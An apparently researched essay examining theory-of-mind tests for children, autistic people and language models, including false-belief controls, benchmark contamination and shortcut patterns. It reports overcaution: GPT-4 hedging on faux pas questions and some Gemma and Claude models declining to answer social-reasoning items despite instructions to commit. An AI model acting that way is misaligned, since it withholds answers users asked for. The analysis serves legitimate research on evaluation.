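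Some studies suggest that much younger children, including infants as young as six months, expect people to act on false beliefs. Researchers record where infants look, how long they look, or whom they try to help, without asking them any questions. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, accepts these results as good evidence that children have the concept of belief long before they pass the standard task. Critics think simpler processes could explain the infants' reactions, and some later attempts to replicate the looking studies failed. Tasks without questions also make extra demands. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes evidence that adults get worse at anticipating what a mistaken person will do when the adults have to attend to a second task.

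The infant findings are too disputed to settle when children first understand beliefs, but Bloom and German's argument doesn't depend on them. Even if children's understanding changes at about four, and the task is a good marker of when that happens on average, a particular child could still fail the task because she misheard the question.

### Memory, language and the point of the question

False-belief tests draw on two executive functions, working memory and inhibitory control. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that a child has to keep two alternatives in mind and hold back the one she knows to be true. But the measured link between executive function and false-belief scores is weak. Westra cites a 2014 meta-analysis that found a correlation of only .22 after adjusting for age and verbal ability. Squaring .22 gives a shared variance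 of about 5 percent, though Westra puts it at 8 percent.

Language seems to matter more, though estimates differ widely. In the studies that Gernsbacher and Yergeau review, spoken-language comprehension predicts nearly half of the variance in false-belief scores, and vocabulary predicts nearly three quarters, about as much as grammar does. Vocabulary can account for more than three quarters of the variance in Strange Stories scores, and vocabulary and grammar can account for nearly half of the variance in Eyes Test scores. But a 2007 meta-analysis that Westra cites found that language accounted for only about 10 percent of the variance in theory of mind scores after controlling for age.

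Age explains part of the gap. Older children know more words and also do better on false-belief tasks, so an analysis that ignores age attributes some effects of general development to language. Gernsbacher and Yergeau's figures also come from single studies, so they show how large the share can be but not how large it usually is. Still, Li and Leung (2024), in *The roles of language and executive function*, tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children and found that language predicted both first-order and second-order false-belief scores after they controlled for age and executive function.

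A correlation with language doesn't show that language is merely an auxiliary demand, because children may learn about beliefs partly by talking about them. Children whose mothers talk more about mental states pass earlier, and deaf children who learn to sign late pass late. A natural experiment began in Nicaragua when deaf pupils at a school that opened in Managua in 1977 started to invent a sign language, which at first had no words for mental states. When Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave adult signers a non-verbal false-belief task years later, those from the earliest group consistently failed, while those from a later group generally passed. The earliest signers had improved a good deal when they were retested several years afterwards, apparently after mixing with the later ones.

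Because the earliest signers were adults and the task used no words, their failure is unlikely to be due to poor memory, poor self-control or difficult wording. The finding therefore fits the view that language helps people acquire the concept of belief. Westra instead suggests that these signers had the concept but lacked experience in treating beliefs as something people communicate about.

He explains three-year-olds' failures in a similar way. People seldom mention a belief when it is obvious. If Sally opens the cookie jar, we say that she wants a cookie and don't add that she believes there are cookies in it. A young child therefore doesn't expect a question about beliefs, and may take "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to mean "Where will she have to look to find it?", in which case the box is the right answer.

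If this explanation is right, clearer questions should help, and they do. Three-year-olds tended to pass when Siegal and Beattie asked where Sally would look *first*. Children also did much better when Hansen said that he and the child both knew where the marble was and then asked where Sally thought it was. These results show that a single form of the question can underestimate what a child understands. They don't prove that Westra is right about the concept, because clearer wording could also help a child who has only a weak grasp of beliefs.

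### What a text version adds

Some of the demands these tests place on children are slight for a language model. It doesn't have to remember where the marble was, because the story is still in its context. The curse of knowledge may not affect it either. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models assigned probabilities to the places where a mistaken character might look. GPT-5 assigned about 100 percent to the place that matched the character's belief and nothing to the true location, even when it had information about the true location. GPT-4o was erratic. It assigned that place 43 percent without the information and about 77 percent with it, which is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts.

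Other demands appear only when researchers turn a scene with dolls into a paragraph or make the paragraph harder. Hu and colleagues discuss several, and the form of the answer adds one more:

- The text may be long, with many characters to keep track of.
- It may use unfamiliar words.
- The answer may depend on a physical fact, such as that people can see through clear plastic.
- The wording may hint at a wrong answer.
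- The scoring may require a definite answer where the text only makes one likely.

In one of Ullman's altered items, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. Models that had passed the version with an opaque bag answered that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. They may have failed to work out what Sam would believe, or failed to connect transparency with seeing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traces many errors of this kind to gaps in models' knowledge of the world, not to an inability to represent beliefs. People also get some of these altered items wrong.

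Hints are harder to notice. Readers assume that the writer included each detail for a reason, whereas someone watching a scene decides for herself what to pay attention to. Hu and colleagues illustrate this by adding three sentences to the transparent-bag story, saying that Sam has no prior knowledge of what is in the bag, cannot smell it and cannot taste it. These facts would add almost nothing if the scene were acted out, but in writing they suggest that Sam has to rely on the label, which leads to the wrong answer.

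A single word can do the same. In a story from Shapira and colleagues' set, a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly," its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. According to the answer key she believes him, but "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused. Companies train chatbots to be cooperative, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this training makes models give too much weight to a label just because the story mentions it. If so, a model could fail because it relies too heavily on inferences about the writer's intentions, and such a failure would be poor evidence that it has no theory of mind.

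### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

The best-documented case of a model failing because it did not give a definite answer is in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on five kinds of task and compared their scores with people's. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but did clearly worse on the faux pas test.

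In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up the new curtains she bought for her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The researchers scored the answer to one question, which asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no. GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt, but tended to say the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses said the speaker did know.

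Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's failure. It might be unable to work out what Lisa knew. It might come up with the right explanation but be unable to rank it above the others. Or it might recognise the most likely explanation but not commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 gave the right answer every time without further prompting, which neither of the first two possibilities would predict.

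Every story in the test contained a faux pas, so the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. A model that always answered "didn't know" would get full marks without reading the story. LLaMA2-70B had beaten the human participants on the original test, possibly this way. A referee, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, raised a related worry. GPT-4 nearly always said yes when it was given no story, asked whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, and told to answer only yes or no. That tendency would not have helped it on the question about Lisa's knowledge, where the right answer was no, but it showed why the test needed items with different answers.

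The researchers then wrote six new stories in three versions each. The remark suggests that the speaker doesn't know the important fact in the faux pas version, that the speaker does know it in another, and neither in a neutral version. They gave these to the models and to 900 people, again asking whether the speaker more likely knew the fact or didn't. Both GPT-4 and the people chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B's answers didn't differ reliably between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge, so its high score on the original test probably reflected a tendency to attribute ignorance.

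GPT-4 still gave unsure answers more often than people did. For the neutral stories, 42 of its 90 answers were unsure (47 percent), compared with 28 of 303 human answers (9 percent). Even when the remark implied that the speaker knew, 17 of GPT-4's 90 answers were unsure, while none of 298 people gave an unsure answer.

These experiments are strong evidence that GPT-4 could infer what a speaker knew, but they give less evidence of why it held back. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training against making things up may have made it too cautious. The referee objected that such caution should also have hurt its answers on the hinting task, which likewise requires going beyond the text. Strachan and colleagues replied that a hint leaves room for open-ended speculation, whereas the faux pas question requires a commitment. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training.

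Also, GPT-4 may not have been wrong. Another referee agreed with it about the story in which Kim's uncle says he loves pies except for apple. The uncle might have known that the pie was apple and assumed that the family knew he didn't like apple pie. Only 78.40 percent of the human participants gave the official answer to that story, compared with 92.16 percent for the curtains story, so "unclear" is a defensible reply to it.

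Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, obtained a much higher score from GPT-4 in November 2023. They told it to give the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes, and they counted expressions of uncertainty separately instead of marking them wrong. GPT-4 scored 92 percent in both English and German, close to the 95 percent that neurotypical adults scored in an earlier study.

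The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, so this result doesn't confirm that GPT-4 only needed to be allowed to commit to an answer. Holl-Etten and colleagues awarded six points per story, only one of them for the question about what the speaker knew or remembered. An 8 percent loss is about half a point per story, so GPT-4 could have missed that question in nearly half of the stories and still scored 92 percent. They also used a later version of GPT-4 and a different edition of the test. The likelihood question is better evidence because Strachan and colleagues changed little except the wording.

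### Telling a missing ability from an unmet demand

Hu and colleagues recommend that test designers state each task's auxiliary demands and add control conditions for them. The studies of children and of GPT-4 suggest possible controls.

| Control item | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same story with an out-of-date photograph in place of the mistaken belief | If the model fails this too, its trouble isn't specific to beliefs |
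| A separate question about a fact the story relies on, such as whether people can see into a clear bag | If the model gets it wrong, it may lack knowledge of the world |
| The same story without the suspicious detail or loaded word | If the error disappears, the wording was misleading |
| The same question with "more likely" or "first" added | If the error disappears, the model had misread the question or was reluctant to commit |
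| Versions in which the right answer is yes, no or "can't tell" | If the model gives the same answer to all of them, it is following a habit |

True-belief controls are also necessary, though they have their own difficulties. A missing theory of mind is a good explanation for failure when a model knows the relevant facts, passes the photograph version, and still fails once the misleading details are removed and the question is clear. LLaMA2-70B partly met that standard. Its question was clear and required no special knowledge, but it still didn't distinguish a speaker who probably knew from one who might not. Without a version unrelated to minds, though, we can't tell whether it struggled with mental states or with weighing evidence in general.

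### Reluctance to commit in newer models

Later models make few errors on the simpler tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, DeepSeek's R1 and a Claude model answered every first-order and second-order Sally-Anne question correctly, and R1 made no errors on six of the seven types of Strange Story. Neither task gives a model much reason to answer that the story doesn't say.

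Some models still avoid committing to an answer when the evidence is less complete. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants on social situations that a user described to them. Four models from the Gemma and Claude families declined to answer in more than a third of cases, despite instructions to commit to an answer. They made relatively few errors, but none of the four was right in more than half of the cases, whereas a majority vote of ten people was right in 88 percent. Many of the other models answered more readily and were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Excessive caution has therefore persisted since GPT-4, but only in some models. The results don't show how often the cautious models would have been right if they had answered, which the likelihood question did show for GPT-4.

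Newer models can also fail by answering a different question. PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* describes a test of 24 models, including R1 and OpenAI's o1. When a user stated a false belief and asked the model to confirm that the user held it, the models often corrected the claim instead. That resembles Westra's account of the three-year-old who is asked about Sally's belief and reports where the marble is. The models may have lost track of the user's belief, or may tend to correct mistakes. Asking "Setting aside whether it's true, what do I believe?" would help separate these explanations.

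Training models to commit more often wouldn't be a safe remedy, because sometimes nobody can know what a person was thinking, and a confident answer would then be a mistake. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) uses situations in which the true motive is unknown and scores each explanation a model offers separately, so "busy or dislikes you" counts as two.

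## Why a passed test need not show a theory of mind

Many autistic people pass theory of mind tests. Psychologists who held that all autistic people lack a theory of mind had to explain this. Some claimed that those who pass use language to "hack out" the answers. Others, including Happé in the paper that introduced the Strange Stories, suggested an unspecified logic or strategy. Gernsbacher and Yergeau object that difficulty with communication is part of the definition of autism. They ask how and why autistic people would solve the tasks through language when non-autistic people, who have no such difficulty, do not.

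Autistic people vary widely in their language skills, and those who pass false-belief tests may be the ones with good language. In studies that compare autistic and non-autistic participants, vocabulary predicts false-belief scores better than diagnosis does. If good language is enough to pass without a theory of mind, it should be enough for non-autistic children too, so a pass would be ambiguous for both groups.

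The "hacking" claim is also very hard to test. If failing shows that someone lacks a theory of mind and passing shows that they found a way round the test, no score can count against the claim that they lack one. To test for such a workaround, a researcher has to describe it precisely enough to find an item where it would lead to a different answer than a theory of mind would. William Fabricius and his colleagues did that for young children.

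### A rule about seeing and knowing

Fabricius and Imbens-Bailey proposed in 2000 that many four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tasks without thinking about beliefs. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, set out the reasoning they think these children use as two rules:

- People who can see something know about it, and people who can't see it don't.
- People who know get it right, and people who don't know get it wrong.

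Together these make up the perceptual access rule, by which anyone who can't see the object will be wrong about it. A child can follow this rule without understanding that Sally has her own, outdated idea of where the marble is.

In the ordinary Sally-Anne task, the rule gives the right answer. A child using it reasons that Sally can't see the marble when she comes back, so she doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. The marble is in the box and the only other place is the basket, so the child points to the basket and passes.

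If the test adds a drawer that plays no part in the story, the rule still implies that Sally will look in the wrong place, but the basket and the drawer are both wrong. A child who follows the rule has no reason to prefer either, and will be right half the time if she picks between them at random. A child who thinks about Sally's belief will still choose the basket.

In a true-belief control, the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box, then goes out and comes back. The correct answer is that she will look in the box. But when she returns she can't see the marble, so by the rule she doesn't know where it is and will look in the basket. Her leaving the room matters because Hedger and Fabricius think children apply the rule afresh only when the situation changes, so a child who uses it could still pass a control in which Sally never leaves.

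In 2003, Fabricius and Khalil gave more than 150 five- and six-year-olds the version with an extra option. Many of the children passed the standard tasks but chose the irrelevant option when it was available. Perner and Horn used a simpler version the same year and concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. Fabricius and his colleagues dispute that result and say they could not replicate it.

The true-belief prediction is more surprising, because it implies that children get worse at an easy task as they grow up. Three-year-olds should pass by saying where the object is, four- and five-year-olds should fail by using the rule, and six-year-olds should pass by thinking about beliefs. Fabricius and colleagues found this pattern among 108 children in 2010. In one of their tasks, a child saw that an M&M's bag held a pencil, then watched the experimenter replace the pencil with M&M's. Many of the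 children in the middle of the age range said that someone who saw only the outside of the bag would think it held a pencil.

Giving each child one false-belief task and one true-belief task shows which way of thinking the child probably used. Among children aged about five and a half in one of the 2010 studies, 58 percent passed both tasks, 25 percent passed only the false-belief task, 13 percent passed only the true-belief task, and 4 percent failed both. Random guessing can't explain much of the 25 percent, because a child who guessed would be just as likely to fail both tasks as to pass only the false-belief one, and only 4 percent failed both. The researchers also classified the children by how they explained their true-belief answers, which put 29 percent in the group using the rule. But this method counts every child who fails the true-belief task as using the rule, so the 29 percent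 is the same 25 percent plus the 4 percent who failed both, and it doesn't independently support the first result.

Hedger and Fabricius conclude that only about 35 percent of children understand belief when they turn five, although about 75 percent pass the standard tasks at that age. Even if they are right, children who pass by using the rule must still work out that Sally doesn't know something, which Phillips and Norby would count as theory of mind. The rule undermines only the narrower inference that passing shows an understanding of false beliefs.

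### A question that seems too easy

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, accept that children of four to seven fail true-belief tasks, but think they fail because the question confuses them. If you and two friends were looking at a cat, and one of them asked you what the other believed it was, you would wonder whether there was a trick. A six-year-old who has just seen Sally watch the marble go into the box may also suspect that the obvious answer is wrong. Three-year-olds don't read so much into the question, so they give the obvious answer and pass.

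If the errors come from a missing concept, changing how the question comes across shouldn't remove them. If they come from confusion, some changes should. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments, with mixed results:

| Change to the task | What happened |
|---|---|
| No question at all: the child looks for a sticker after a helper points to a box | All ages from four to seven passed the true-belief version |
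| A camera takes the place of the person | Children passed the photo versions but failed the matching true-belief task |
| An adult or puppet who missed the events asks the question (three experiments) | Children still didn't pass the true-belief task |
| The character's belief changes from false to true, or the reverse | Children still failed |
| The experimenter warns that some questions are meant for babies | Children passed if they did the true-belief task first, but failed if they did it second |

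The sticker and camera results do little to distinguish the two accounts. In the sticker task, a child who always trusted the helper would pass the true-belief version and fail the false-belief version, as four-year-olds did. And a rule about what people see and know doesn't apply to photographs.

Other details are harder for Fabricius to explain. In the camera experiment's true-belief task, the character came back before the object moved, watched it move, and stayed. By Hedger and Fabricius's account, children who use the access rule should then expect her to be right, yet the children did worse than chance. In the warm-up to the "babies" experiment, the experimenter held up an object such as a bell in plain view and asked what the character thought it was. Fourteen of 18 children either wouldn't answer or named something else, such as a nut. The character could see the object, so the access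 rule can't explain these responses. After the experimenter explained that the question was as easy as it seemed, 17 of 18 answered correctly.

The confusion account therefore explains true-belief errors better, although Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür can't say why only some of their changes worked. The account doesn't explain why children in the 2003 study chose an irrelevant third option, since they were answering false-belief questions, which aren't trivial. Some children may use the access rule, and others may find the control question strange.

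A two-location false-belief item therefore can't show whether a model is reasoning about beliefs or using the access rule. A true-belief control can, but a wrong answer to the control is ambiguous. Strachan and colleagues found that LLaMA2-70B's high faux pas score probably came from a tendency to attribute ignorance, which is similar to the access rule.

### Kosinski's eight scenarios

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) is the best-known study to use true-belief controls with language models. The first version had none, and Kosinski added them after reviewers asked for changes. In the final version, published in 2024, half of the forty tasks follow the Sally-Anne pattern and half the Smarties pattern. Each task has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed copy of each. After each scenario, the model completes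 one sentence about the facts and another about the character's belief. It passes the task only if it completes all sixteen sentences correctly.

In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows how two simple rules would do on the belief question for each of the four basic stories.

| Story | Where John will look | Always naming the cat's real location | The access rule, strictly applied |
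|---|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat while John is out | Basket | Wrong | Right |
| John watches the move, goes out and comes back | Box | Right | Wrong |
| Mark moves the cat while John is out, then tells him | Box | Right | Wrong |
| Mark takes the cat out while John is away, then puts it back | Basket | Right | Wrong |

The reversed copies give the same pattern. A model that always named the real location would therefore answer six of the eight belief questions correctly, or 75 percent, without using any information about John. Under Kosinski's scoring, neither this model nor one that used the access rule would pass any tasks.

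Under this scoring, a model can also fail most tasks even if it handles most scenarios correctly. If it handles each scenario correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it passes a task with probability *p*⁸. At 90 percent accuracy per scenario, it would pass only 43 percent of tasks (.9⁸). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 percent, which would require about 96 percent accuracy per scenario if its errors were independent (.75 to the power of one eighth). They probably weren't, because a model that misunderstands a story may get several versions of it wrong. Depending on how GPT-4's errors were grouped, its accuracy per scenario could have been anywhere from 75 to 97 percent.

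The comparison with six-year-olds, who also average about 75 percent, is therefore rough. Kosinski took the children's figure from a pooled analysis of 178 studies, which he says usually scored answers less strictly than he did. A child who answered 75 percent of individual questions correctly would pass very few of his tasks.

The controls affected older models much more than GPT-4. The davinci-003 version of GPT-3, from November 2022, solved 90 percent of the tasks as first written. Its score fell to 60 percent after Kosinski revised the stories and to 20 percent after he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent. Most of davinci-003's apparent success could therefore have come from a much simpler strategy, such as assuming that the character is always mistaken.

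GPT-4's answers are better evidence, but the controls don't exclude every alternative. One rule fits all the cat stories: John will look in the last place where he saw the cat or heard that it was. Following this rule could count as attributing a belief, or as a useful habit learned from stories about people looking for things. The difference would show only in situations unlike these. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski. They want wider controls for associative learning, of the kind researchers have developed for animals. Kosinski thinks models that pass might deserve credit for a theory of mind, but also accepts that memory and patterns of wording probably explain some of the correct answers.

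GPT-4 showed signs of such patterns even where it was right. In one control, Sam opens a bag, sees popcorn inside, and then reads a label that says "chocolate". GPT-4 usually had her tell a friend that she had found popcorn, but in 11.5 percent of 1,000 repetitions it had her report chocolate, as if the label mattered more than what she had just seen.

### The pull of the word "thinks"

Kosinski used commercial models, whose training data and design are mostly secret. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most date from 2023 and 2024, and none is close to the strongest models of 2026. The study used twelve stories on the Sally-Anne pattern, each in sixteen versions. The versions differed in whether the character saw the object move, which of the two places the story mentioned first,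 and whether the last sentence was "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...".

They measured how likely each model was to continue with the starting place or the final place. A model is *sensitive* to belief if it favours the starting place more strongly when John missed the move than when he saw it. That is a weaker standard than getting the answer right. Suppose a model chooses between the two places and gives the starting place a 70 percent chance when John missed the move and 55 percent when he saw it. The model is sensitive to what John saw, but it gets the true-belief story wrong because it still favours the starting place.

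Fourteen of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to belief. The best answered 74.5 percent of items correctly, the average was 56.4 percent, and guessing would give 50. The 613 people tested each completed one story and were right 82.7 percent of the time. Larger models generally did better, and a tenfold increase in size added about eight percentage points.

Both models and people were also more likely to choose the starting place when the last sentence used "John thinks" rather than "John looks for". One explanation is that we tend to say someone *thinks* something when it is doubtful or untrue, and that they *know* it otherwise. A model can learn that association from ordinary text. It may then favor the starting place whenever the word "thinks" appears, which gives the right answer in a false-belief story and the wrong one in a true-belief story.

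This effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, but what John had seen affected people much more than it affected any of the 41 models. So statistical patterns in language could explain why "thinks" misleads people, but patterns of the kind these models learned don't fully explain how well people keep track of what someone knows. The effect of "thinks" also fits Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür's account of children, since just mentioning a belief seems to suggest, even to adults, that it may be false.

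In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tracked the same effect by giving the stories to copies of Olmo2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. Pythia models of every size stayed around chance. The two larger Olmo2 models, which were trained on more than ten times as much text, improved late in the main stage of training. Improvement seems to require both a large enough model and enough training data.

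As the largest model, Olmo2 13B, suddenly became more accurate on false-belief stories without the word "thinks", it suddenly became less accurate on true-belief stories with that word. Both changes would follow if the model had become more inclined to name the starting place without getting any better at tracking who saw what.

The average results over the whole of this training show how strong the pull of the wording was:

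| How often Olmo2 13B favoured the starting place | Without "thinks" | With "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move | 29.5% | 67.5% |
| Character saw the move | 21.9% | 49.7% |

Adding "thinks" raised the figure by 38 points in false-belief stories and 28 in true-belief stories. Whether the character had seen the move changed the figure by only 18 points with "thinks" and 8 without it. These are averages over many saved copies of the model, and the finished model did better. The further training that turns a model into a chatbot helped with false-belief stories that lacked "thinks", but it didn't remove the effect of the word.

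Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who moved the object. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta always knows where the wine is, but when the last sentence began "Marta thinks", Olmo2 13B favoured the garage. It was more likely to make this mistake when David had missed the move.

Olmo2 13B usually answered correctly when asked where the wine was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But when asked who had first put it in the garage, it tended to answer Marta. Anyone who worked out David's belief from the events would need to know that he had left the wine there, so Olmo2 13B probably did not get its correct answers about David from a coherent understanding of the story.

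These errors are a good reason not to read much into a pass by this particular model, but they are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models, which Trott and colleagues expect would probably score higher. Testers can easily check any model for such errors by asking about both the character who knows the truth and the one who doesn't, and by wording the question with and without "thinks".

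### Leaked items and repaired tests

A model may also pass because it saw the test in its training data. The Sally-Anne story appears in many textbooks, articles and web pages, and language models train on huge amounts of such text. This problem, called contamination, makes perfect scores on the Sally-Anne test, like those R1 and a Claude model achieved in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, hard to interpret on their own. Trott and colleagues say contamination is virtually impossible to detect in models whose training data is secret.

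Researchers usually write new items so that the models they test won't have trained on them. Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write the stories in August 2021, and the models he tested had trained on text collected before September of that year. But once items are published, later models may train on them. Trott and colleagues reused stories first published in 2023, so some of the later models in their sample could have trained on those stories. Researchers can at least check when developers publish a model's training data, as Olmo2's do.

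A model that has learned the usual plot of a false-belief test can also answer a reworded version it has never seen. *ToMBench* (2024) found that a GPT-4 version from November 2023 beat people on false-belief items, though it was about ten points behind them overall. The paper attributes this to the items' formula, in which one person typically moves something without another knowing, and the question is about the other's belief. Kosinski replies that a memorised formula would not be enough for his controls and reversed stories, which require different answers. That is a good reply to the suggestion that a model remembers only the standard plot, but true-belief controls are also common in the published literature, so a model could have learned the formula for those too.

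Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, try to deal with both problems by generating stories from a plan that specifies who is present at each event. This lets them produce new stories as needed and change what a character sees without changing anything else. They also include questions about the state of the world that don't require tracking anyone's mind. Most models did better on these questions than on the theory of mind questions. If the models had just been bad at following the stories, they should have scored similarly on both.

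Some benchmarks have needed repeated repairs. In 2018, Nematzadeh and colleagues generated a set of Sally-Anne stories from templates. A year later, Le and colleagues judged them too formulaic to be a fair test and made a new set with irrelevant sentences and events in varying order. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the new set. Each repair dealt with the shortcuts somebody had noticed, with no way to know how many remained.

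The same difficulty arises when a model improves. Suppose researchers publish items that a model fails, such as Ullman's story about the transparent bag, and its successor passes them. The successor may understand what people can see through clear plastic, or it may have trained on the published items or many others like them. New items built on the same principle, but with different objects and a different plot, would help distinguish between these explanations.

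### Patterns that only a machine would use

Researchers usually check a benchmark by having people read it. People notice confusing stories and wrong answers, but they are unlikely to notice patterns such as the correct answer tending to share more words with the question than the wrong one does. A language model can pick up such a pattern. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) use "machine validation" to mean checking for patterns that a model might exploit but a person wouldn't.

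A survey of 16 studies that tested language models for theory of mind found that almost all had checked their items for problems people can spot, but fewer than half had checked for patterns people can't spot. By the survey's count, every study that reported a model beating people had left out the second kind of check.

To see whether the unchecked benchmarks were easier, Soubki and Rambow trained three small, old models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base) on some of the items in each of four benchmarks and tested them on the rest. These models have between 110 and 248 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, and nobody thinks they have much social understanding. If they do very well after a little training, the items probably share a simple pattern.

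| Benchmark | Did a model beat people, according to the survey? | Accuracy of the small models |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | No | 66% on yes-or-no questions, 49% on multiple choice |
| Common-ToM | No | 61% |
| BigToM | Yes | 93–97% |
| SimpleToM | Probably | 97–100% |

This contrast is a good reason to distrust high scores on BigToM and SimpleToM, but it doesn't show that larger models get those scores by using the same pattern. The small models were trained on items from each benchmark, whereas a large model usually answers without such training and may never have had a chance to learn the benchmark's quirks. Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that the benchmarks might simply be easier, and that a poor score by a small model doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts.

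Their survey result is also not clear-cut. SimpleToM came with no human scores, so they had to guess that models would beat people on it. They also count Strachan and colleagues among the studies without machine validation, although the follow-up stories that revealed LLaMA2-70B's tendency to attribute ignorance seem to fit their own definition of such validation. And researchers who look hard for shortcuts may also write harder questions, which would lower models' scores even if no model used a shortcut.

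Still, training a small model takes little effort, and the result is useful either way. Soubki and Rambow recommend doing it for every new benchmark. If the small model does suspiciously well, researchers can look for the cause, for example by counting how many words each answer shares with the story. They can also score simple rules directly, as in the table of cat stories, before giving the test to any model.

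## Harder and altered tests for those who pass

When a pass looks suspicious, researchers can fix a flawed item or give the test-taker a harder test. Autism researchers were using harder tests decades before anyone gave a false-belief task to a language model, and critics have accused them of changing the standard after people had met it. Anyone who writes a new test each time a model passes the old one could be accused of the same thing.

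### From Sally-Anne to the Strange Stories

The claim that autistic children lack a theory of mind began with failures on the Sally-Anne task, but some autistic children passed it. Baron-Cohen then reported that autistic participants tended to fail a second-order task. Some autistic people passed that too. Happé then reported that autistic people who had passed first-order or second-order tasks still failed her "advanced" test, the Strange Stories.

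Matthew Lerner, an autism researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*, remembers the early years of this work as "fairly fruitful". The harder tests seemed to pick up difficulties that the easier ones had missed, but many later studies didn't find those difficulties. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote five studies that contradict the second-order result, which came from only ten autistic participants.

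They also report a pooled result for more than a dozen replications of the Strange Stories finding. In the original studies, the average scores of autistic and non-autistic people were 1.70 standard deviations apart. In the replications, the gap was 0.23, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-autistic person would outscore a randomly chosen autistic person 88 percent of the time with the larger gap and 56 percent with the smaller one.

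### Moving the goalposts

LaCroix (2026), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, distinguishes a strong claim, that autistic people lack a theory of mind, from a weak one, that they often have difficulty with it. He argues that the strong claim explains too little and that the weak one rests on flawed research. He also argues that researchers have protected the theory by changing their criteria and explaining away results after the fact.

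Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) reports that when autistic people passed a task, researchers called it too simple and introduced more complex ones. Meanwhile, the definition of theory of mind expanded to include eye contact, joint attention and social motivation. Philosophers of science call a research programme "degenerating" if it survives through adjustments like these instead of making new, risky predictions. LaCroix goes further and calls this one pseudoscience. According to the notes to *Zombie Pseudoscience*, a NeuroDiving podcast episode with LaCroix, the deficit view has come to seem unfalsifiable.

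The main defence of harder tests is that a test at ceiling, meaning one on which nearly everyone gets full marks, can't reveal differences among the people who pass. When a patient reads the top line of an eye chart, an optician moves on to smaller letters, because someone can read the top line and still need glasses. But if she had said the patient was blind, his reading the top line would have proved her wrong, however much trouble he then had with the smaller letters.

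The strong claim resembles that diagnosis. Baron-Cohen called the condition "mindblindness" and described it as universal among autistic people, so each autistic person who passed a sound test was evidence against the strong claim. The weak claim is more like saying someone needs glasses, and harder tests are a reasonable way to investigate it.

Sixteen researchers, including the three who wrote the Sally-Anne study, defend a claim of this weaker kind in their reply to LaCroix, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?* They argue that he ignores a very large number of meta-analyses. The weaker claim is also falsifiable, since the Strange Stories could have shown no difference between the groups, and in many later studies they showed none. LaCroix's charge of unfalsifiability would be justified if the claim's supporters refused to count such results against it.

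A harder test is a fair successor, and not a moved goalpost, if it meets these conditions:

1. Researchers say in advance what counts as passing and what a pass would show.
2. People who passed the earlier test keep the credit for it, unless there is independent evidence that they used an alternative route.
3. The new test is harder because it requires more of the ability in question, not more vocabulary or memory, and control items check this.
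4. People who are supposed to have the ability take the new test too, and most of them pass.

The suggestion that autistic people "hack out" their answers fails the second condition, because nobody had independent evidence that they did. The Strange Stories do better because they include control stories, but they depend heavily on vocabulary, which is a problem under the third condition.

### The transparent bag

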